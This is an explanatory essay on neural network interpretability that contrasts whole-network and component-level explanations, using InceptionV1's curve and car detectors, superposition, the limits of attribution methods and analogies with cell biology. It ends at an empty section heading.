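# Explaining Neural Networks by Their Parts or as a Whole: The Case for Intermediate Concepts and Whether Interpretable Components Must Exist

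## Two ways to explain a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Training sets their values by running the network on examples and adjusting the settings a little at a time until the outputs are right often enough. People therefore know exactly what arithmetic a trained network performs, but usually do not know why it gives the right answer. Interpretability research tries to explain why. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how these systems learn but not what they learn.

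Researchers can explain a neural network in two broad ways. They can treat it as a single function and describe how its outputs depend on its inputs, or they can work out what each internal part does and derive the behaviour of the whole from the parts and their connections. Many researchers who take the second approach believe it is the only way to fully explain a large network. Their position depends on the network having parts that a person can understand, and it is not obvious that such parts must exist.

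### Layers, weights and activations

InceptionV1, an image classifier, is a convenient example because researchers have studied its internals closely. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it under the name GoogLeNet. Its input is a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in all. Its output is a list of 1,000 probabilities, one for each category, such as "Siberian husky". The network has 22 layers of computation between input and output.

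Each layer consists of neurons, and a neuron is a small calculation. It takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and replaces the total by zero if it is negative:

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the outputs of neurons in the previous layer (or, in the first layer, pixel values), w₁ to wₙ are the weights, b is the constant, and y is the neuron's activation, the number it produces for this picture. "Activation" can also refer to the list of these numbers for a whole layer. Training sets the weights and constants, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with each picture. An earlier neuron raises the later one's activation if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

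Engineers call the cut-off at zero a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Without it, the 22 layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

InceptionV1 also applies the same neurons at many places in the image, which is called convolution. The layer mixed4c, a little past the middle of the network, has 512 different neurons, and the network applies each one at every point of a 14-by-14 grid. The connection between two neurons is then often a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. This lets a neuron respond to one thing in the upper part of its window and another in the lower part.

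### A car detector, explained twice

One neuron in layer mixed4c responds to cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced its connections back through the preceding layers and found that it takes input from neurons that respond to car windows and wheels. Windows activate it more strongly at the top of its receptive field, and wheels at the bottom.

An example with invented numbers shows how the formula can turn that into a detector. In this example, the window neuron and the wheel neuron each have activation 1 when their object is in the right place and 0 otherwise. Both have a weight of 2, and the constant is −3. With windows alone, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, which the cut-off turns into 0, and wheels alone give the same result. With both, the total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the neuron fires. The real weights are messier, but the principle is the same.

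An end-to-end explanation of this behaviour would describe the output directly in terms of the raw inputs, without naming anything in between. It would have to state which combinations of 150,528 pixel values raise the probability of a car category and which lower it. This would be manageable for a network without cut-offs, since one table of weights would describe it completely. Most networks cannot be described this simply, though *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) points to one special family of language models whose linearity allows a description purely by inputs and outputs.

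People usually produce a local explanation instead. A saliency map, for example, is a heat map over one picture that marks the pixels the answer is most sensitive to. It may well highlight the wheels. But Barez and colleagues object that such a map leaves out how the network represents those pixels and what later layers do with them. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which used the same classifier, questioned whether pixels are a good unit of explanation, because what a pixel means depends heavily on its neighbours and its value changes when someone brightens the photograph. It proposed asking whether the "floppy ear" detected at a particular spot mattered for the answer "labrador retriever", rather than whether the colour of the pixel there did.

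A component-level explanation gives each internal part of the network a role and derives the whole behaviour from the parts and how they connect. In a network that recognises cars, for example, early neurons roughly respond to edges and curves, later ones respond to shapes such as wheels and windows, and the car neuron fires when windows sit above wheels. "Wheel" and "window" are intermediate concepts, which are properties that the network computes between input and output and that a person can use to describe the later steps.

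The phrase "end-to-end interpretability" has recently acquired a different sense. In the essay *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, it means training an AI assistant, from start to finish on one measurable task, to answer questions about another network. "End-to-end" here describes how the assistant learns. The assistant still reads the network's activations, whereas the other sense of the phrase leaves the inside of the network out.

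### Features, circuits and components

A feature is a property that a network represents internally, such as the presence of a wheel. In the simplest case, one neuron represents one feature, as the car neuron does. In general, a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The 512 activations of mixed4c at one place in the picture are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. A single neuron is one axis of that space, but any fixed mixture of neurons (such as half of one minus a third of another) is also a direction, and a network can use it to represent information just as well.

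A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them that together carry out some computation. For example, the window detectors, the wheel detectors, the car neuron and the weights connecting them form a circuit. Researchers can interpret a weight only once they know which features it connects. Olah compares a weight to a line of code such as "y = x + 5", which a reader can't understand without knowing what x and y stand for.

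Researchers disagree about how to divide a network into parts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) found the word "feature" used for single neurons, for directions, for entries in a list of directions learned by a separate program, and for the nodes of a circuit, and attributed this inconsistency to a real disagreement about the right level of analysis. "Component" is a safer general term for any internal part that serves as a unit of explanation, including a piece of the weights, and a decomposition divides the network into components that together reproduce what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that the choice of component is itself a hypothesis, which the evidence may overturn. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, point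 out that designers can often compress a computation of several layers into fewer, or spread it over more, so the boundaries between layers need not match the boundaries of anything intelligible.

### When one neuron has several meanings

Olah and colleagues found that the network has a car neuron in layer mixed4c, but that in the next layer it spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mainly respond to dogs.

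A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. The best-known example responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether it was detecting a shared property, such as roundness, researchers generated images that make the neuron fire as strongly as possible. The images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts side by side, which suggests that the neuron responds to each of these things separately.

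Polysemantic neurons make a network hardest to explain when they connect to each other. Suppose a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings. A single weight connects them, and it multiplies the first neuron's output regardless of which meaning activated it. Understanding what the weight is for therefore requires considering 5 × 5 = 25 pairings of meanings. The network might rely on two of them while other weights cancel the side effects of the remaining 23, but the weight's value doesn't show which two matter. If each neuron had one meaning, there would be only one pairing to examine.

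Olah and colleagues suggest that training produces a neuron that responds to both cars and dogs, even though the network already had a clean car neuron, because of superposition. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so a later layer can still tell them apart, and the network saves neurons for other uses.

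Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect on purpose in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a tiny network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them with a ReLU. When all the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

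Rarity matters because overlapping directions cause few errors when features seldom appear together. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength 1, a readout along its own direction gives 1, a readout along either neighbour gives cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and a readout along either of the two far directions gives about −0.81. The cut-off removes the negative readings and a small negative constant removes the 0.31, so a single feature is read without interference. But if two features that are not neighbours appear together, each reads only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, and the network's output is wrong.

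How far this applies to large models is less certain. Barez and colleagues still list superposition as a hypothesis for language models, partly because other researchers have shown that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Some evidence also suggests that overlapping features can be separated. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) studied a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations, using a sparse autoencoder (a small extra network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions). This split the neuron largely into two separate curve detectors, leaving a third, mixed feature that shrank as the method's settings became stricter.

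### What makes an explanation faithful

An explanation of a neural network can be clear but wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two ways it can be right. Behavioural faithfulness means that the explanation and the network give the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness also requires that the intermediate values the explanation predicts at each step closely match the activations inside the network. Both come in degrees and hold only relative to some range of inputs.

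Suppose a program recognises cars by their headlights and number plates, and agrees with InceptionV1 on every photograph in a test collection. The program is a behaviourally faithful explanation of InceptionV1 on that collection. It is not explanatorily faithful, because InceptionV1 recognises cars by detecting windows above wheels, and nothing in the program corresponds to that. The difference might show only on a photograph of a car with its number plate removed. An end-to-end explanation can only be behaviourally faithful, since it makes no claim about the steps between input and output. A component-level explanation does make claims about those steps, so it can be faithful or unfaithful in both ways.

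Matching activations layer by layer makes sense only if layers are sensible units, and Gauderis and colleagues doubt that they are. They propose instead that each component's description should be detailed enough to reconstruct what the component does, within a set tolerance. This also rules out descriptions that are true but uninformative, such as calling a neuron "a mathematical function".

A component is interpretable if a person can state its role and use that statement to predict what the component will do. Someone who accepts the account of the car neuron should expect it to respond weakly to an upside-down car, and to lose most of its response to cars if its connections to the wheel detectors are set to zero. Olah and colleagues use much the same test for circuits, in that someone who understands a circuit should be able to say what will change when its weights change. Observing that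 the output gets worse when a neuron is switched off is not enough. Hu and colleagues stress that this shows the neuron matters but not what it computes, and that other parts of a network sometimes compensate for the loss.

By this standard, the car neuron is a plausible case, but the curve detectors in an earlier layer are better documented. Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for them. They checked how the detectors responded to artificial curves and to rotated real images. They also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of it, and the result behaved much like the original.

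### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Understanding a few neurons well does not show that whole networks can be understood this way. That depends on four questions, and a favourable answer to one does not answer the others.

Before looking for simple parts in a particular network, we can ask whether such parts exist at all, that is, whether a complicated function from inputs to outputs can be built from small steps that each involve only a few quantities.

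The parts of a neural network may not be meaningful to people. A step can be simple arithmetic and still correspond to no concept that anyone has. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which might rely on some chemical structure that no chemist has yet recognised. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system. They call this the moderate form of explanatory optimism, and they say interpretability depends on it.

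Training may not produce interpretable parts. Even if a tidy network for recognising cars and dogs exists, training may produce an untidy one that works equally well. The car feature spread across dog neurons is a small example of this.

The parts may not stay simple in larger networks. The largest language models already had hundreds of billions of weights when Olah wrote in 2022. A car detector in InceptionV1, a 2014 vision model that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, is weak evidence about what the parts of those language models are like.

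## Why an explanation in terms of raw inputs grows too large

The best-known argument that a large network needs a component-level explanation comes from the 2022 essay in which Olah compares a network with a compiled computer program. A compiled program is the list of machine instructions that a computer runs, without the variable names and comments of the original code. In the analogy, the network's weights correspond to the instructions, its architecture to the machine that runs them, its activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron or a direction to a single variable. Reverse engineers often manage to work out what a compiled program does, although it accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. Olah's account of how they manage it gives the following argument about networks:

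1. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.
2. Nobody can survey an exponentially large set, so nobody can understand a large network as a table that pairs each input with its output.
3. A program's code determines its behaviour on every input and is far shorter than such a table. So are a network's weights.
4. Reading code requires knowing what its variables stand for. Reading weights likewise requires knowing what the activations they connect stand for.
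5. The activations of a layer also form a space of many dimensions, which nobody can survey as a whole.
6. Anyone who wants to understand the whole network must therefore divide its activations into parts that a person can understand separately.

The exponential growth in the first premise is called the curse of dimensionality. If each of InceptionV1's 150,528 input numbers can take 256 values, as in an ordinary digital photograph, the number of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits.

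### The parity of thirty bits

The difference in length can be calculated exactly for parity. The parity of a list of bits is 1 if the list contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Suppose someone wants to explain when the parity of 30 bits is 1, using only the individual bits.

One natural format is a list of sufficient conditions, such as "if bits 3 and 7 are both 1, the output is 1". *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) uses the standard definition, in which some of the input values are sufficient for an answer if the answer stays the same whatever the other values are. For parity, flipping any bit flips the output, so each condition must specify all 30 bits and covers exactly one input. Half of the 2³⁰ inputs have odd parity, so the list has 2²⁹ = 536,870,912 entries and would take 17 years to read at one entry per second.

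The alternative is to go through the bits in order and keep a running parity. It starts as the first bit. At each later bit, the new running parity is 1 if the old one and the bit differ, and 0 if they are the same. This takes 29 steps with two inputs each, and the only intermediate concept is "whether the number of ones so far is odd". A network can carry out a step with two ReLU neurons. If s is the running parity and x the next bit, the new running parity is

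max(0, s + x) − 2 · max(0, s + x − 1)

which gives 0, 1 and 0 when s + x is 0, 1 and 2. So 58 neurons are enough for the whole task. A thirty-first bit would double the length of the list but add only one step to the procedure.

Some behaviours can be completely explained in one line without mentioning anything inside the network, as in "the output is 1 when the number of ones is odd". "The output is the input in alphabetical order" likewise describes a sorting program on every input. Olah's argument doesn't rule out such short descriptions, so it needs the further premise that the behaviour in question has no short specification in terms of raw inputs. That is very plausible for recognising cars, since people train networks for such tasks precisely because nobody can write the rule in terms of pixels. Not every function has a short step-by-step description either, and showing which ones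 do requires proof.

Even with a short specification, someone would have to check that a particular network meets it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) sought to prove that small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) reach at least a certain accuracy on a task they had been trained to do, finding the largest number in a short sequence. The brute-force proof treats the network as a black box and runs it on every possible sequence, which becomes unworkable for larger networks or longer sequences. Knowing how the network finds the maximum allowed them to write shorter proofs. According to the summary in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), more faithful accounts of the mechanism led to tighter guarantees and more efficient proofs. The networks were tiny and the task had a known right answer, but this is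 direct evidence for the second and third premises.

### Ways of avoiding the survey

One way to avoid the curse of dimensionality is to study toy networks. A network with ten binary inputs has only 1,024 possible inputs, and a person can check them all. Olah accepts that this gives full understanding, but says it sidesteps the problem. Studying a toy network doesn't explain the behaviour of a large one unless the two share some parts.

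A more serious proposal is to consider only realistic inputs. Nearly all possible pictures look like static, and nobody needs to know what a car detector does with static. Olah was once invested in this approach, but now replies that the set of realistic inputs still has very many dimensions. For example, an arbitrary object could enter the frame of any natural photograph from any side. As a made-up illustration, if each of 40 objects could be present in or absent from a street scene, there would be about 1.1 trillion combinations, before accounting for the objects' positions or the lighting.

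It is also hard to know in advance which realistic inputs matter. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, discuss CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A labelled apple is a realistic input, but ordinary reliability testing had not led anyone to foresee the mistake. Researchers could explain it, and predict others like it, after they found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

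Some networks can be described using only their inputs and outputs. Olah's example is the attention-only transformer, a simplified language model that keeps the operation for moving information between words but omits the usual layers of neurons. A programmer can likewise describe some functions by their arguments and return value alone. Olah considers these very special cases. Designers can create others by limiting how inputs interact. A neural additive model, for instance, computes a separate function of each input, or of each small group of inputs, and adds up the results. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* extends the range of such models for which a computer can find provably minimal sufficient conditions, and shows how the computation required depends on the interactions. This approach works poorly for parity because all 30 bits interact at once.

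The remaining option is to explain the network's behaviour only near one input, which Olah describes as roughly the approach of saliency maps. This avoids the curse of dimensionality because it describes the function over only a tiny part of the input space. Kästner and Crook add that each such explanation may be useful to the person affected by a particular decision, but even a large number of them would not show how the system works as a whole or what it will do in a new situation.

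### Scoring each input

Local explanations of this kind are usually input attributions, which score each input by its importance to one output. The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. Basic saliency maps use the gradient as their score.

Gradients can understate an input's importance if the output has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.993, so x accounts for nearly all of the output. But the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, which makes x look irrelevant.

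Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. For input i the score is

(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

where S is the output, x the actual input and x̄ the baseline. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the score is the full 0.993. The scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

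SHAP scores inputs using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. It adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each changes the output, and averages each input's change over every possible order. Since a network can't run with some of its inputs missing, researchers average its output over plausible values of the missing ones. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* describes two common ways to choose those values, which can give different scores.

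When SHAP is applied to the parity of 30 random bits, the average output stays at exactly 1/2 until the last bit is added, because the missing bits are as likely to make the total odd as even. The last bit then moves the output to 1 or 0. Each bit comes last in one thirtieth of the orders in which the bits can be added, so when the parity is odd, every bit gets a score of 1/30 × 1/2 = 1/60. All 536,870,912 inputs with odd parity therefore receive the same 30 scores. The scores are correct because the bits matter equally, but nobody could recover the parity rule from them.

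Scores for pairs of inputs can miss or misrepresent interactions among three or more inputs. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) proved that for the parity of three bits, some standard pair scores are zero for every pair, while others assign pairs values of plus or minus 1/4, although no pair has any effect without the third bit. Their alternative separates what an input contributes alone from what it contributes only in combination with others, and it classifies the three bits correctly. Calculating it exactly requires considering all 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs, so they have to sample when n is large. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested a range of methods on networks trained to compute logical functions, and none captured all the information needed for the answer in every case.

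*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general limit on methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each. For model classes as rich as neural networks, methods with both properties can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

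Suppose a model has one input, and its output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input. Completeness then requires the input's score to be 1, whether the function is rising, falling or flat near the actual input. So a doctor can't use the score to find out whether slightly lowering a patient's blood pressure would lower the predicted risk.

The theorem shows that these methods can fail, not that they fail on every network. The plain gradient, which is not complete, answers the doctor's question for a small enough change. So does changing the input a little and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such repeated queries when someone has a specific question. But each query answers one question about one input, so these queries don't explain the whole network either.

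Correlated inputs cause further trouble. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with two inputs. One is the right answer minus an unrelated disturbance, and the other is the disturbance alone. The best model adds them, which cancels the disturbance and leaves the answer. The second input carries no information about the answer by itself, yet the gradient, integrated gradients, SHAP and several other methods assign it importance. The paper suggests that age could play this role in a medical model. If a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, the model may still need age to correct for how normal blood pressure changes over a lifetime.

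The methods are right that the model uses age, but a single number can't show whether the model uses it as evidence of disease or to correct another measurement. A component-level explanation could state which, but its author would also have to know how the inputs are related in the data. Haufe and colleagues point out that the same weights would have a completely different interpretation if the inputs were independent.

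When two inputs are nearly copies of each other, even ranking them by importance is a problem. Training the same kind of model twice can produce one model that relies mostly on the first input and another that relies mostly on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same from one model to the next, and order every pair of inputs.

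### Checking attribution against a random network

All these results assume that the scores depend on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some popular scores barely do. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the saliency maps each time. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

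The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests, as it should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while tracing the output back to the pixels, gave nearly the same maps even after the researchers had randomised every weight. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. With integrated gradients, randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for the answer and which against it, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible, so a viewer might not have noticed anything wrong.

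Later work has qualified these findings. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the tests on images of two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the right object for the trained network and looked different for a random network. The paper concludes that the original task had confounded the results, though it agrees that nobody should use a method whose maps don't depend on the network. *Playing the network backward* (2026) warns that some measures of similarity between maps stay high after randomisation for reasons unrelated to the quality of the method.

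The problem still occurs in practice. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied the test to a crop-disease classifier, using SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. After the researchers randomised the final classifier and the last block of layers before it, the new maps still had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the originals, where 1 means the pixels are ranked identically. The correlation fell to 0.32 only when they randomised earlier layers too. A map can pass this test by depending on the weights and still be a misleading explanation.

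Some of these weaknesses also affect component-level explanations. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* scores each hidden neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, and acknowledges that all current attribution methods may be somewhat wrong. A score for a "floppy ear" neuron is more meaningful than a score for a pixel, but a neuron whose effect has levelled off will still get a misleadingly low score, just as a pixel would.

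### Variables and modules

Olah thinks a complicated system can be interpreted only if its variables are understandable, and that modularity then makes interpretation easier. Many people instead assume that modularity makes such a system understandable. Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts with strong interactions inside them and weak interactions between them, as a well-organised program divides into separate functions. A program written as one giant function might be hard to follow, but Olah finds the prospect of a program whose memory has no coherent variables "terrifying".

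In the parity example, suppose a program keeps two running parities, p for the bits in odd positions and q for those in even positions. A reader who knows what p and q stand for can follow the program even if the code is one long block. If the program instead stored p + q in one memory cell and p − q in another, dividing the code into functions would help little, because every line would still operate on mixtures of p and q. The reader would first have to recover p and q. Polysemantic neurons present a similar problem.

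Olah offers this argument as an intuition from the experience of programming. The distinction is also less sharp than it appears, because if every variable is understandable, a person can consider each weight separately as a connection between two known features. Olah calls this the ultimate kind of modularity.

Programs have an advantage here because most bytes hold one thing, a simple layout that suits both programmers and hardware. Olah sees a partial counterpart in networks. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which often encourages features to line up with single neurons instead of arbitrary mixtures of them.

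### Laptops and laptops that fall from the sky

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who works on modularity in networks, has defended a version of the part-by-part approach. In the 2020 post *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, Filan proposed that developers should understand an AI system's internal mechanism well enough to detect serious dangers before deploying it. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that this was far too demanding. Shah had extensive training in computer science but did not understand laptops at that level, even though people design laptops to be understandable and write textbooks about them.

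Filan answered that laptops are in fact a good example of the kind of understanding required. The companies that make them understand the intermediate subsystems and how these combine to produce the laptop's behavior. Nobody needs to think about every logic gate at once. Someone working on the whole machine can treat lower-level faults as a small random error rate, while other people study those levels in detail.

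Shah accepted the point about laptops and dropped the example, but kept the objection. Engineers came to understand laptops over decades, as they designed the parts. Explaining a trained network is more like explaining a laptop that fell out of the sky before anyone had made one. Shah also roughly estimated that training an image classifier cost about $50 in computing at the time, while researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years, or $2.5 million, trying to understand one. Filan thought later efforts would be cheaper because researchers had learned what to look for.

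The disagreement shows a limit of the software analogy. A reverse engineer can assume that a program has meaningful variables because a person wrote it, but nobody wrote the variables of a trained network. Olah's argument establishes that people need understandable parts to understand a large network fully, but it gives no reason to believe that a given network has such parts, and Olah openly assumes that interpretable features exist. A network's internal variables might have no meaning that anyone could state in terms of the inputs. Filan, too, regards it as an open question whether people can understand neural networks in this way. Filan suggests that it might be impossible to extract the necessary information from a typical network in polynomial time, that is, with computation that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

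## The comparison with cell biology

The software analogy assumes that a network has meaningful parts. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues explained why they expected to find such parts and compared their work with the early study of cells. In 1839 the German physiologist Theodor Schwann claimed that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that each cell is a distinct entity and a building block of the organism, and that cells form freely, much as crystals do. Biologists still accept the first two claims, but the third was badly wrong, since new cells come from the division of existing ones.

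*Zoom In* makes three claims about neural networks on this model:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions in the space of activations, and people can study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. Olah and colleagues call this universality.

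"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) describes its three claims as speculative, but says a strong claim is worth stating clearly even if it may prove false, as Schwann's theory that cells form like crystals did. The paper had only anecdotal evidence for universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks, and treated it as less essential than the other two. If universality is false, interpretability would resemble cell biology in a world where every species had its own unrelated set of organelles. People could still study cells, but they would probably restrict themselves to a few important species.

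Olah and colleagues also take encouragement from the history of the microscope. By their account, scientists made little use of it for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, whose drawings included the first picture of a cell. Hooke's discovery changed biology even though it was qualitative. This matters for interpretability because some researchers in the field worry that their own results are too qualitative to count as science.

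The same history is less encouraging about timing. Hooke's *Micrographia* appeared in 1665, 174 years before Schwann's claims. Hooke saw cells in a slice of cork but had no reason to think that all living things consist of them.

### Curve detectors

The main exhibit in *Zoom In* is a family of neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. Olah and colleagues chose them because they fall between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepts, and detectors for ears or faces, which many researchers doubt. They applied seven tests:

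1. They generated images that make a detector fire as strongly as possible. The images showed curves. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation, so curves must cause the firing.
2. They looked at the photographs that activate a detector most. These contained curves at the expected angle, while photographs with a moderate effect tended to contain flawed or slightly rotated curves.
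3. They drew artificial curves. A detector fired only near its preferred angle, and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.
4. They rotated photographs that activated one detector. Its response faded as the detector for the next angle took over.
5. They read the incoming weights and found a method for detecting curves.
6. They looked at which later neurons use the detectors, and found neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces.
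7. They rebuilt a detector by hand from the method they had read in the weights, with similar results.

Tests on the weights suggest that these neurons detect curves. Someone who saw only the photographs that most excite one of them might call it a clock detector, because many show clocks. A 5-by-5 grid of weights links each cruder curve detector in the previous layer to each detector in mixed3b. If both prefer the same angle, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the later neuron fires when small pieces of curve line up along a larger one. If they prefer opposite angles, the weights along the curve are negative.

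Olah and colleagues acknowledge that a detector might still fire for something else in rare cases, and that it has many small incoming weights whose role they don't understand. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried to measure how much of one neuron's behaviour the label "curve detector" covers. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The strongest activations reliably came from curves. But the neuron fires in only 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata noticed no curve in many of the images that activated it weakly.

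To judge how much weak activations matter, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied the size of each activation level by its frequency. On this measure, an activation of 500 that occurs once in a thousand cases counts as much as an activation of 5 that occurs once in ten. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the total. They attribute the rest to noise and labelling mistakes. Cammarata began to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves, and visualisations of what had activated the neuron often revealed faint curves that the labelling had missed. This explanation is plausible, but they constructed the visualisations from the activity of earlier neurons, including cruder curve detectors, so the visualisations show what the network responded to and can't independently establish that the photograph contained a curve.

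The family of curve detectors also had gaps at certain angles, which no neuron in mixed3b covered well. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later found curve detectors for those angles by looking for directions instead of single neurons. This supports the claim that features are directions. It also means a neuron-by-neuron search had missed members of the most thoroughly studied family in the network.

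### Why biologists expect to find parts

Curve detectors show that some parts of one network are understandable. Biology gives a more general reason to expect parts in systems that nobody designed.

Few biological functions come from a single molecule. Haemoglobin carries oxygen, but no single protein amplifies the chemical signal that leads a yeast cell to mate. By the late 1990s, some cell biologists were arguing that the right level of description is the module, a group of molecules that performs a fairly self-contained function. Some modules are separate in space, such as the ribosome, which builds proteins. Others are separate because their molecules bind only to particular partners.

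Biologists have tested whether modules are real by taking them out of the cell. They have rebuilt protein synthesis and DNA replication from purified ingredients in a test tube. They have also moved the channels and pumps that produce nerve impulses into cells that normally produce none, and those cells then produced impulses. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used only measurements of how easily sodium and potassium cross the membrane to simulate the nerve impulse correctly, before anyone knew which proteins were responsible.

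Evolution may favour modules because they make change easier. A protein that affects everything in a cell is hard to improve, because a change that improves one function will probably damage another. Proteins that interact with many others, such as the histones that DNA winds around, have changed very little. Researchers have studied by experiment whether training a neural network creates a similar pressure.

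John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, once thought there was no reason to expect understandable structure in organisms or neural networks. In *Book Review*, Wentworth (2019) describes a biologist who used simulated evolution to produce an electronic circuit and asked an engineer to analyse it. The engineer refused because nobody had designed the circuit to be understandable. Wentworth came to reject this view largely because of the biologist Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology*.

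Alon studied a network of 424 nodes and 519 connections that describes how proteins called transcription factors switch genes on and off in the bacterium *E. coli*. If the connections were random, each would have a 1 in 424 chance of leading back to the node it started from, so about 519/424 ≈ 1.2 of them should do so, give or take 1.1. In the real network, 40 do. The feed-forward loop, in which X regulates Y and both X and Y regulate Z, occurs 42 times against an expected 1.7. Biologists call such overrepresented patterns motifs, and Olah and colleagues borrowed the term for patterns that recur in InceptionV1.

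A feed-forward loop can filter out brief signals. Suppose Z switches on only when X and Y are both present, and Y takes time to build up after X appears. A brief burst of X ends before there is enough Y, so Z switches on only if X is sustained.

Wentworth's other argument is that few designs work reliably in a noisy cell, and that people can understand the ones that do. For example, a cell has to measure a signal outside it even though the number of its receptors varies by chance. Some cells solve this with receptors that both activate and deactivate the same internal molecule. If R is the number of receptors, T the total number of internal molecules and A the number that are active, the two processes balance when

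aR(T − A) = dRA

where a and d are the rates of activation and deactivation, which depend on the outside signal. R cancels, leaving A = aT/(a + d). The reading no longer depends on how many receptors the cell happens to have. A receptor that undoes its own work looks wasteful until someone does this calculation.

A textbook, however, contains the mechanisms that biologists have managed to understand. A similar selection may make the map of the *E. coli* network look simpler than the network itself, because tangled connections are harder to detect. A network can also be non-random without being understandable. Badly written software, for example, is far from random, but people struggle with it because everything depends on everything else.

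Wentworth replies in part that any system looks like noise to people who don't yet understand it, so a mechanism missing from the textbook may be one that nobody has explained yet. That is true, and it means the omission isn't evidence that the mechanism is opaque, but it doesn't show that the mechanism can be understood. Alon's examples refute the view that evolution never produces understandable parts, but they can't show what fraction of a cell, let alone of a neural network, consists of such parts.

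### Testing the methods on a radio and a microprocessor

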